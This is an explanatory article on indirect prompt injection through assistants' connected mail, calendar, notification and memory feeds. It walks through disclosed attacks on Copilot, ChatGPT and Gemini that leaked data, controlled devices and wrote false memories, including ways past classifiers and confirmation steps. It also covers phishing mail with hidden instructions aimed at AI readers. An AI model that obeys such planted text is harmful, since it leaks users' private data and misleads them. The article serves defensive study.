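# Personal data feeds as an injection channel for AI assistants with connected accounts

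## How other people's text reaches an assistant through its user's accounts

An AI assistant is a chatbot built on a large language model, and its connected accounts are the services its user has let it read or act in, such as a mailbox, a calendar, a shared drive, a patient portal or the app that stores a smartwatch's readings. The messages, records, files and measurements it receives from these accounts make up a personal data feed. Users write little of this material themselves, though they tend to regard it as their own because it sits behind their password. Most of a mailbox comes from other people and companies, and a work calendar fills up with other people's invitations.

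Text in a feed can mislead the assistant even if its writer has no access to the account or the assistant. Often the writer only has to send a message. Security researchers have mostly studied this problem as prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, but a feed can also mislead an assistant without containing injected instructions.

### From a question to a page of strangers' words

Suppose a user types "what do I need to deal with today?" into an assistant connected to mail and a calendar. The language model inside the assistant cannot open a mailbox. It takes in text and produces text, and ordinary software around it does the fetching. The developer documentation for the Claude models, Anthropic's *How tool use works*, gives the order of events:

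1. The software sends the model the user's question, along with a list of available tools, such as one that searches mail and one that lists calendar events.
2. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and the details to use, such as today's date.
3. The software runs the search and collects what comes back, the tool return.
4. The software sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's own reply and a further message that holds the tool return.
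5. The model either produces another tool call, perhaps to open a long message in full, or writes its answer.

Strangers' words enter at step 4. On every round, the software assembles one long text and gives all of it to the model. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes typical agent designs as working this way, combining user prompts, earlier conversation, tool calls and tool returns in a single context. After two or three rounds, that context may hold eight words from the user and several thousand from other people.

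Providers package tool results differently. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes an interface that places each tool result in a block of type "tool result", inside a message whose role is "user". The block can contain plain text, images or documents. A stranger's email therefore arrives in a message with the user's role, inside a block that identifies it as a tool result. This format is a convention of the interface and does not by itself show how the model treats the contents.

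### Why the model has no built-in boundary

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, converts each token into a list of numbers, and predicts the next token. It processes instructions and data in the same way. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p ‖ d), where F is the model, p is the task prompt, d is the data, and ‖ joins the two strings end to end. Nothing in that computation stops d from containing instructions.

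Older software had a similar weakness called SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers largely fixed this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database engine can never interpret a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such fix, because a model only ever predicts the next token. David C thinks that developers may never fully fix prompt injection and should design systems on that assumption.

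*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a mathematical version of the claim. It proves that perfect prevention of injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space, if nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof doesn't rule out perfect prevention in a different architecture that keeps the two apart, and it doesn't show how often attacks succeed.

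Developers label each stretch of text with role tags, which mark it as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and train models to rank these sources. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour give every instruction an authority level in a system called the Chain of Command. OpenAI reports that training on conflicts between more and less trusted instructions made its models more resistant to injections in tool returns. A model can therefore develop a strong tendency to ignore orders in an email. But it learns this tendency from examples, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice that falls short of a hard security boundary.

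*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how far role tags determine whether a model internally represents text as coming from a user or a tool. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags differed, the classifiers could learn nothing else. The researchers then put users' words from 200 real conversations inside tool tags, and found that the way the text sounded outweighed the tag. In four open models, the classifiers gave those words an average probability of 76 to 88% of being user text, and the probability for tool output never passed 20%.

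In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the attack worked 2% of the time in the group where the planted command registered least as user text and 70% in the group where it registered most. The four models that Ye and colleagues probed had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so the finding may not fully apply to the largest commercial systems.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

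In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's public guidance gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot to drop its previous instructions and reveal its hidden rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker steers the assistant by placing instructions in content it reads. The user is honest and is usually the one harmed.

The concept comes from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had assumed that whoever attacked a language model was also its user. Greshake and colleagues built a test application on OpenAI models of the time, including GPT-4, and gave it tools similar to a present-day assistant's: web search, reading and sending mail, an address book, and a small memory. The researchers prepared all the content these tools returned. In one demonstration, an incoming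 email caused the model to look through the address book and send the same malicious text to the contacts, as a computer worm would. In another, the model saved part of an attack in its memory. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read its notes from the last conversation, which compromised it again.

The paper also reports that planted text worked on a real product, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat. These were demonstrations without measured success rates, on models that providers have long since replaced. The paper's lasting contribution was to show that the route existed for mail and memory before most people had an assistant connected to either.

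### Three ways a feed can mislead

In the familiar case, someone plants an instruction in text the assistant will read. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of an inbox where one message contains an instruction to forward all files to an outside address. The assistant receives that instruction in the same context as the user's request and may carry out both.

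Some injections falsely claim that an action has been approved. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The request is ordinary, and real approvals do arrive by email. Whether the assistant should act on it depends on whether the department head really approved the refund and whether paying refunds falls within the delegation, meaning what the user has authorised the assistant to do and within what limits. An assistant that disregarded every such statement would not be fooled by false approvals, but it would be a poor assistant because it would also ignore genuine ones.

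False data is wrong content that gives no instruction, whether someone planted it or made an honest mistake. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models that could all say, without looking anything up, that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. When the researchers altered the search results to name Albert II instead, several models gave that answer. The experiment used web search and other general tools, not personal accounts, but a similar error could happen there. If a clinic's reminder gives the wrong date for an appointment, the assistant could put that date at the top of today's list. The result would be the same whether a receptionist mistyped the date or somebody forged the reminder.

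One message can combine a planted instruction, a claim of permission, and an honest mistake by a genuine sender, but different checks catch them. Knowing who wrote a sentence helps with the planted instruction. It helps less with the claim of permission, which someone has to confirm with the user or the supposed approver, and it may not help at all with the honest mistake.

Formal definitions of security can miss this last case. Qu and colleagues propose a condition they call judgment integrity, J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d). Here q is the user's request, d is the outside content, and δ is any addition to that content that has no bearing on the right answer, such as self-praise in a paper sent to an automated reviewer. The assistant's decision, J, should be the same with or without δ. The condition is sensible, but it doesn't cover a wrong appointment date, because the date does bear on the answer.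 Even a flawless reasoner would repeat the wrong date if it had no other information.

### Who can write to each feed

Feeds vary widely in how easily outsiders can add to them and in how much of their content the user ever looks at. Both also vary between products, so the table shows what is typical.

| Feed | Who can write to it | What the user normally sees | What the assistant reads |
|---|---|---|---|
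| Mail | Anyone who has the address | Senders' names, subject lines, and the messages they choose to open | The text of every message the search returns, with quoted replies and sometimes text that the mail program does not display |
| Calendar | The user, colleagues with editing rights, and often anyone who sends an invitation | Title, time and place | The same, plus the description and guest list |
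| Notifications | Any installed app, and anyone who can reach the user through one | A line or two, for a few seconds | The notification's text, where the device shares it |
| Shared documents | The owner, everyone with editing rights, and the authors of anything pasted in | The pages they open | Text extracted from the file, which may include comments and passages nobody has opened in years |
| Health records | Clinicians, laboratories, office staff, and patients through forms | Recent results and visit summaries | Whatever entries the portal releases, old ones included |
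| Wearables | The sensors and the maker's software, other apps with permission, and the user by hand | Charts and daily scores | Numbers with times attached, or the maker's summary of them |
| Assistant memory | The assistant, from the user's words and sometimes from content in a feed; the user, in the settings | Little, unless they open the settings | The saved notes, again and again in later conversations |

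Mail is the most exposed feed in the table, since a stranger can write to it for free. Health records and wearables are much harder for an outsider to reach. Their more common problem is errors, such as an outdated diagnosis still on file or a night's sleep data recorded while someone else wore the watch.

The last two columns matter as much as the second because attackers can deliberately widen the gap between them. Greshake and colleagues placed instructions in parts of a web page that a browser does not display, and Bing Chat followed them when it read the page from the browser's sidebar. David C describes a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate. A person looking at either page would see nothing wrong.

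Most of the gap between what a user reads and what the assistant reads arises without any trickery. A user skims forty subject lines and opens five messages, while the assistant may read all forty in full. The assistant may already have read an obvious scam that the user deletes unopened. When the assistant answers with a summary, the user doesn't see the clues that would have exposed the scam, such as a strange address or clumsy formatting.

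Memory strips content of its provenance (where it came from, who wrote it and what has happened to it since), so a saved note looks like something the user told the assistant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which text from an untrusted document or website ended up among the user's saved memories, and argues that third-party content should never have been able to influence them. A single bad email can affect conversations weeks later, even after the user has deleted the email.

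### Trust in an account, a sender and a statement

"I trust my email" can mean several things, and an assistant's designer has to separate them. Trusting the account means believing that the service is genuine and that the messages are in the user's mailbox. A secure login supports that belief, but it does not establish who wrote the messages.

The name on a message is weak evidence that its sender can be trusted. *Caging the Agents* (2026), on the security of AI agents in healthcare, describes a case in which an impostor took control of an agent by changing a display name. In another case it describes, an agent's memory file linked to an online document that outsiders could edit. Someone later added instructions to the document, and the agent tried to shut down other agents and sent unauthorised mail. The agent trusted its own memory, and the link extended that trust to whoever edited the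 document.

Even a correctly identified sender may be wrong, or may have no authority to instruct the assistant. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied sellers who control only the text attached to their own product. These sellers were who they appeared to be and had every right to publish there. The researchers left the public facts about the product unchanged, but added generic instructions for the assistant to favour the product and connect it to the user's needs. Simulated users then chose that product more often in all 18 combinations of test environment and user model, with average increases of 34 to 77 percentage points across the three environments. Real shoppers might well respond less, but Wang and colleagues are still right that permission to publish something does not bring authority to direct the reader's assistant.

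Users can grant that authority. Someone who tells an assistant to follow a particular recipe has authorised its steps, as Qu and colleagues note, though only for cooking the dish. The assistant therefore needs some reason to think a statement is true before relying on it as fact, and a reason to think the user would want an instruction followed before acting on it.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

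Demonstrations on commercial assistants show whether an attack can work on a product that people use. They usually cover one version of the product at one time, and a success after many tries looks the same as a success on the first. Attacks found in real mail show that someone is trying this outside research, which laboratory tests cannot show, but finding the message does not show that an assistant followed its instructions.

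Attack success rates have to come from controlled experiments, which measure the share of attempts in which the assistant does what the attacker wanted. These experiments can also compare models or change one detail at a time. Their mailboxes and users are mostly artificial, so I would not assume that a 30% rate in a test applies to real inboxes.

 Formal arguments are about what no system of a given kind can guarantee, and they hold only under their stated assumptions.

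Tests of defences measure how far a safeguard lowers the attack success rate and how much it reduces utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the assistant still completes. A good result against a fixed list of old attacks is much weaker evidence than a good result against an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to that defence. Providers' reports show which safeguards are in place and which decisions are left to the user, but providers choose what to publish. Users' reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but they cannot show how common those failures are.

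## Demonstrations on commercial assistants

Since 2024, security researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders can take control of a commercial assistant through a message that reaches its user's mail, calendar or phone. The best-documented cases concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. In all the main cases, the researchers told the provider privately and published only after the provider had fixed the flaw. These reports show that the attack was possible on the version tested, but not how often it would succeed or whether the current version is vulnerable.

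Many of these reports use the term "zero-click" to mean that the victim does not have to open the attacker's message or click on anything in it. The victim still has to use the assistant, because a planted message has no effect until the assistant retrieves it. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) use the label "1/2-click" in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, since the user must ask about mail or meetings but probably does so several times a day anyway.

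### Mail and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an office assistant that answers questions by searching an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can email an employee and so add text to the mailbox it searches.

*Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes an early attack by this route, which used a Copilot flaw from February 2024. A phishing email led the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and hide it in a link in its answer. The information left the company only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

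EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) removed the need for a click. Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, found it in January 2025, and *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. An employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with genuine material. Instructions in the email made Copilot select the most sensitive information in its context and write it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically requested the image, which sent the information to the attacker's server. Copilot could leak data just by displaying an answer, even though, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in their case study, *EchoLeak*, it could not send email on its own.

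Aim's attack got past four of Microsoft's safeguards. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, a browser rule limited the sites from which images could load, and Copilot normally cited the messages it had used. Ravia writes that a classifier will inherently struggle to detect such an email, because the email's instructions could easily pass for instructions to the recipient.

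The attack could reach anything in Copilot's context at the time, including the whole conversation, any files Copilot had fetched and the names of the user and organisation. This was less than the whole mailbox, but the context containing the attacker's instructions also held whatever the employee had asked about. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the test email in response to questions on various workplace topics, but gives no retrieval rate.

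According to Reddy and Gujral's timeline, Microsoft began partial repairs in April 2025 and fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. Ravia writes that Aim knew of no affected customers and that Microsoft had confirmed there were none. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These scores reflect how easily a flaw could be exploited and how much damage it could do, not how many people have tried to exploit it.

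The same team, by then part of Cato Networks, presented three more zero-click ways to get data out of Copilot in *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December. The attacker's email could sit unread in the inbox until Copilot retrieved it in response to an ordinary request from the user. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) lists the three routes out as an image address, a link to a saved file, and code. Microsoft fixed them on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

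Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that in the image case, the data travelled through Bing, Microsoft's own search service. EchoLeak had used a Microsoft Teams service in a similar way. A rule that trusts a company's own web addresses protects data only if none of the services behind them can be used like this, and Microsoft has a great many services.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's researchers as concluding that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells protection against such attacks. The conclusion is still fair on one point, since eighteen months after Aim published EchoLeak, an outsider's email could still steer Copilot, and Microsoft was still blocking the routes for stealing data one at a time.

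### Mail and ChatGPT's research agent

Users can connect Gmail to ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads many sources before writing a report. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack on this setup. A user asked for something routine, such as a summary of the day's email, and one of the messages contained instructions formatted so that a person would not notice them. The agent followed the instructions. It collected names, addresses and other private details from the inbox and sent them to the attacker by opening one of the attacker's web addresses with the details included in it.

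In ShadowLeak, the final request came from OpenAI's servers rather than the employee's browser, as it had in EchoLeak, so a company watching its own network would have seen nothing leave. Radware says an affected organisation would have had no evidence to examine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says more cautiously that the leak could be missing from the records of the user's browser and the company's devices.

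This makes the lack of known victims harder to interpret. According to the same paper, the demonstration was not evidence of a public campaign against real users, and none appears in these accounts. But most people who might have reported such a campaign had no practical way to notice it. OpenAI was in a much better position to detect one because its own systems made the requests.

Radware gives a rough success rate, which is unusual. A simple version of the attack worked about half the time in repeated runs, and a refined version worked considerably more often. The researchers don't say how many runs they made, so the figure shows little more than that the same message sometimes worked and sometimes failed. It also comes from an attacker's test setup, where the researchers knew the user would ask a suitable question.

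Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), by Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT). Radware published its findings on 18 September.

Two of Radware's broader claims warrant some caution. Radware describes a test on Gmail, but says that any data source connected to ChatGPT could leak in the same way. This is plausible because the mechanism doesn't depend on mail. Radware also calls the flaw "impossible to prevent" because the attack requires no human decision. OpenAI did fix it, though users may have been unable to prevent it themselves. Radware ends its page by inviting readers to try its own product for protecting AI agents.

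### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Nassi and colleagues used their own accounts to test three versions of Google's assistant: Gemini on the web, Gemini on a phone, and Google Assistant. The attacker needs only the victim's email address, and plants text in the title of a calendar invitation or the subject line of an email. The user then asks something like "what are my next events?" In many of the tests, Gemini did nothing unusual until the user's next reply, which could be as ordinary as "thanks". The paper also lists shared documents as a channel, but all the tests it describes begin with an invitation or an email.

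A calendar invitation could open a window in the user's home because of how Gemini's agents share information. Gemini has specialised agents for the calendar, mail, home devices and the phone, and a central model, the orchestrator, decides which of them to call. Google had designed the agents so that they could not call each other and each kept its own context private. But the calendar agent still had to return its results to the orchestrator, and those results included the invitation's title. Text planted in the title therefore entered the orchestrator's context, where it could affect every agent the orchestrator controlled.

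The paper sorts 14 scenarios into five threat classes and rates the risk of each:

| Threat class | Scenarios | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning (planted text affects one conversation) | Reading out abuse; promoting an investment; offering a phishing link | High; medium; very high |
| Long-term memory poisoning (planted text affects saved notes) | Spreading disinformation | Low |
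| Tool misuse (the agent that read the text misuses its own tools) | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium |
| Automatic agent invocation (a different agent acts) | Opening windows; turning on a boiler; switching lights | Critical; high; high |
| Automatic app invocation (another app on the phone starts) | Downloading a file; locating the user; streaming video through Zoom; sending out meeting titles; sending out email subjects; spreading a worm | Medium; high; critical; very high; critical; critical |

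The strength of the evidence varies across the scenarios. The paper describes new tests for 11 of them. For phishing, the researchers argue that an attacker could replace the link in their investment test with a malicious one. For disinformation, they rely on earlier work by Rehberger. They reason that their email test could be extended into a worm, but they did not run this attack. The successful tests extracted little data: the titles of six meetings in one, and the subject of an email in another. The last class of attack worked only on Android.

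The ratings combine impact and likelihood. Impact is the worst of four scores, for financial, operational, safety and privacy harm. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher number means an easier attack. Most of the scenarios scored 3 for ordinary equipment, 2 for moderate expertise, 3 for being possible at any time, 2 for needing only an email address, 3 for taking less than a day to prepare, and 2 for depending on a common user request:

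(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". All six scores measure how easy the attack is, not how many people want to carry it out or how often Gemini follows the injected instructions. An attack can therefore be rated "very likely" even if nobody has attempted it outside a laboratory.

The paper's headline figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its text places 10 of the 14 in that range, which is 71%. The higher figure would fit if the researchers counted the Zoom attack twice, since they ran it through both the calendar and email, but the paper does not explain it. This small difference matters less than how the threats were selected. The researchers chose which scenarios to analyse, so the percentage does not measure what share of real attacks would be serious.

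A Google Calendar setting determines whether a stranger's invitation reaches the calendar. Users can allow invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond to the emailed invitation. The stricter settings would block many strangers, but Nassi and colleagues point out that they would not block a spouse, a boss or a former friend, and some of the scenarios, such as finding out where someone is, would appeal mainly to people who know the victim.

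The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement for the paper on 26 June, Google listed the defences it had deployed, including more requests for user confirmation, stricter handling of web links and better classifiers. Google says it tested these defences by rerunning the original attacks and many variations. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working products. Google did not say in the statement whether anyone had misused the flaws.

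Another calendar attack on Gemini became public on 19 January 2026, when SiliconANGLE published *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). The security company Miggo had planted text in the description of an invitation. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that the attack began when the user asked Gemini about their schedule. Gemini gave the user a harmless answer, but it also summarised their meetings, including private ones, and saved the summary in the description of a new calendar event that the attacker could see.

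The attack used the calendar both to deliver its instructions and to extract the data. No data went to an outside website, so a filter on web links would not have caught it. Each step was also something a user might reasonably request, such as summarising meetings or creating an event. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it before Miggo published. SecurityWeek doesn't say when Miggo reported the flaw to Google, so it is unclear whether the attack worked against the defences Google had announced the previous June.

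### Phone notifications

The security company SafeBreach, which employs one of the three researchers who wrote *Invitation Is All You Need!*, returned to Gemini to find out how to get past those defences. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair*, published on 3 June 2026, used phone notifications as the feed. Gemini on Android has a tool for reading notifications to the user, and the text of a notification usually comes from whoever sent the message. An attacker who can message the user on WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, SMS, Instagram or Messenger can therefore get text to the assistant.

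This gives attackers more ways to reach the assistant than a mailbox does. A user with strict mail filters and a locked-down calendar might still receive messages from strangers in one of a dozen apps. Most people would not think of a chat app as connected to their assistant, since the two are connected through the phone and the user never linked them.

In the simplest attacks, the planted text changed only what Gemini told the user. For example, it could produce a false error message with a link to click. SafeBreach considers messages falsely attributed to real people more dangerous. In one demonstration, the attacker's message caused Gemini to announce an invented WhatsApp message from a named colleague, asking the user to upload research files to a shared folder.

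In a second version, Gemini took the name of a real sender from the notifications already on the phone and attributed the false message to that person. The attacker therefore did not need to know whom the user trusted, and the same planted text could work on many people. SafeBreach imagines this happening to millions of victims, but it did not test the attack on that scale.

The false attribution works because someone listening to Gemini while driving relies on it to identify the app and sender of each notification, which they would see for themselves if they were reading the screen. SafeBreach thinks the victim would be very likely to comply. This is believable for a routine request from a manager, but the company did not test it on people who were unaware of the experiment.

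Getting Gemini to act was harder. SafeBreach first tried the delayed technique from the earlier study, in which an ordinary reply set off the planted action. Gemini refused every time, so Google's fix had worked against the attack it was built for. The researcher then used trial and error to learn what Gemini would accept and devised a new approach, which makes this an adaptive attack. Users thought they were answering a harmless question, but Gemini's safeguards treated the reply as permission for a different action that the users could not perceive.

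With that approval, Gemini again opened windows and controlled other home devices. SafeBreach also got it to start Zoom and stream the user's video. For this demonstration, the researcher changed settings on the test phone so that SafeBreach's web address led to a local server. A real attacker would have had to set up the website's side properly, so the demonstration was slightly less than a complete attack from outside.

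Some effects outlasted the conversation. The earlier study's delayed technique had failed to change Gemini's long-term memory or create recurring tasks, and SafeBreach suspected that Google checked those features more strictly. The new approach did both. In one test, Gemini saved a false name, "Danny", for the user. In another, it created a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm. The false name is fairly harmless, but it showed that a chat message from outside could write to the assistant's memory. The daily task is more worrying because it would bring the assistant back to a feed that the attacker can write to. SafeBreach adds that Gemini's memory belongs to the user's whole account, so a message to the phone could also affect a computer or smart speaker, but it infers this from the design and describes no test of it.

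SafeBreach reported the findings to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated the attacks. SafeBreach does not say whether real attackers had used them, and it gives no success rates for the versions that worked. Its demonstrations are also weak evidence about Gemini in June 2026, when the report came out, because Google's fix was by then more than six months old.

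In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi and colleagues calculated that a good combination of defences would reduce the likelihood of every attack class to "unlikely". They assumed that an attacker would then need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. SafeBreach's researcher got past Google's defences by experimenting with the product, and reported the result less than two months after Google's June statement. This suggests that Nassi and colleagues overestimated what an attacker would need, but it does not refute their calculation, because Google may not have deployed the exact combination of defences they had in mind.

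### How the cases compare

| Case | Feed | What the user did | What the assistant did | Reported and fixed | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Mail | Asked Copilot a work question | Leaked data through an image in its answer | Reported January 2025; fixed May 2025 | None known to Aim or Microsoft |
| *Invitation Is All You Need!* | Calendar, mail, shared files | Asked about events or mail, then often replied | Changed its answers, deleted events, controlled home devices, started apps and leaked data | Reported 22 February 2025; defences in place by 26 June 2025 | None reported in the paper |
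| ShadowLeak | Gmail | Asked for a summary or search of the inbox | Opened an attacker's web address containing private details | Reported 18 June 2025; fixed early August 2025 | No public campaign known |
| SafeBreach's notification attacks | Phone notifications | Asked for notifications; for actions, also replied | Invented messages, controlled devices, started Zoom, saved memories and scheduled tasks | Reported 17 August 2025; fix confirmed 14 November 2025 | None reported by SafeBreach |
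| Miggo's calendar attack | Calendar | Asked about the schedule | Copied private meetings into an event the attacker could see | Fixed by 19 January 2026 | None reported by SecurityWeek |
| ReLeak | Mail | Made an ordinary Copilot request | Leaked data by three routes | Fixed 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 | None known to Cato |

None of the six demonstrations required the user to open or click on the attacker's message, except in phishing scenarios, where the user has to follow a link that the assistant offers. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, ReLeak and Miggo's attack each needed only a single ordinary request. Many of the Gemini attacks that controlled devices or started apps also needed a further reply, which gave the user another chance to notice that something was wrong.

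An attack on an assistant that processes messages as they arrive would not need even the user's first request. Nassi and colleagues warned in 2025 that this would make a fully automatic attack possible. They gave Apple's automatic notification summaries as an example of a feature that already processed messages this way, but did not test an attack on such a feature. The same reasoning applies to any personal agent that checks a mailbox in the background without waiting for its user.

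*Invitation Is All You Need!* rates phishing as a very high risk, although it only requires changing the assistant's answer and can look mild beside attacks that open windows. SafeBreach's false messages work in a similar way. Restricting the assistant's tools does not prevent these attacks, because an assistant that cannot send, delete or buy anything can still tell its user that the boss wants some files uploaded, and the user can do everything the assistant cannot.

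In attacks that move data, the way the data gets out matters as much as the planted instruction. Copilot's answers could load images, ChatGPT's agent could open web pages, and Gemini could create calendar events that other people could see. These are normal features, and few users would think of them as ways to send information to a stranger. Attacks that act on the world, such as opening a window or starting a video stream, depend even more directly on what the user has connected. Gemini can open a window only if the user has linked it to home devices.

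Some widely reported attacks on the same products did not come through a feed. The Cloud Security Alliance describes SearchLeak, in which one click on an innocent-looking link let an attacker extract mail, calendar entries and files through Copilot. *New attack turned Microsoft 365 Copilot into 1-click data theft tool* (Toulas, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw at the start of June 2026. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. Another extension in the same browser could make the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar by faking the user's click. Both attacks targeted data in the connected accounts but entered by another route, so checking incoming mail for planted instructions would not have stopped them.

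Researchers carried out all of these demonstrations, but criminals have also begun to hide instructions for AI assistants in phishing emails, according to findings by the security company Barracuda reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

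## Attacks found in real mail

The phishing emails that Barracuda described on 7 October 2026 contained one lure for the mailbox owner and another for the AI assistant that summarises the mailbox. Two weeks later Sublime Security, another company that sells email protection, saw an invoice fraud with hidden text aimed at AI agents that read mail. The published accounts include no cases of an assistant obeying the instructions planted in these emails.

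### Barracuda's phishing campaign

Barracuda's sample looked like ordinary internal mail. According to Mascellino, its "From" and "To" addresses were the same and it came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a message by its sender's reputation. The lure for the human reader was a password-protected attachment, with the password given in the message. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malware.

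The hidden text could make an assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. This matters most for people who ignored the email at first, because they might go back to it after seeing it at the top of a summary.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for a summarising assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details. As with SafeBreach's false messages, the attack would rely on the person reading the summary to act on it.

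Barracuda lists four common ways to hide such text: comments in the email's code, styling that makes words invisible, encoded text, and zero-width characters. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, adds that the text may never reach the model, depending on how the assistant's software extracts and prepares the email. A message that is harmless to one assistant could therefore be dangerous to another.

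Mascellino notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Barracuda also has a commercial interest in email threats. Help Net Security's *Barracuda introduces AI-powered email security with automated threat response* (2026) covers a product Barracuda launched that June.

### The $88,000 invoices

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes an invoice fraud that Sublime observed on 22 October 2026. The emails mostly went to financial controllers. They impersonated a North American cybersecurity company, enclosed an invoice for about $88,000, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. The senders also posed as the target company's founders or chief executive and included fake reply chains.

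All of that is standard fraud. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of over a million emails with much the same elements: a fake chief executive, a made-up email thread, a forged invoice, and a request for nearly $50,000.

The new part was an instruction, invisible to people, for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the target company. The address included a variation of the controller's username, which suggests that the attacker had researched the targets.

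Forwarding an invoice is a small request that an agent handling office mail might carry out many times a day. Trent points out that this step alone could put the invoice into a payment queue or in front of a colleague who expects invoices. Because it would come from the controller's mailbox, the colleague might reasonably assume that the controller had approved it. An assistant that can only write summaries could not have forwarded the invoice.

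Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some identified the injection and recommended reporting it. Trent does not report any model forwarding the email, or the number of trials, emails sent or payments made.

Sublime Security found the emails with a detector that it sells. Its product page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, lists its report on the fraud under 26 October, five days after a company news item about stopping email prompt injection. A rise in such reports could therefore partly reflect companies starting to look for these attacks, though this is no reason to doubt that the emails existed.

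### Hidden text written for spam filters

Most of the hidden text that Sublime finds in phishing mail is meant to mislead security software. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime described a fake cloud-storage renewal notice that contained invisible text copied from an Adidas newsletter. Another phishing email, disguised as a health insurance announcement, hid a passage from a romance novel. The attackers apparently hoped that an AI filter would weigh the harmless text against the suspicious parts and let the message through.

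Sublime calls both passages "indirect prompt injection", although neither contained an instruction and so neither was a prompt injection in the usual sense. It uses "direct" for attempts to make an agent act, so the October fraud would count as direct. These definitions make Sublime's figures hard to compare with anyone else's.

Other emails do contain instructions for the filter. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* reports a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with instructions for the scanner to classify it as benign. Attackers' intentions are not always clear. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* quotes a researcher who thought a phishing email strongly suggested injection but could not rule out that it contained meaningless filler or a deliberate false trail.

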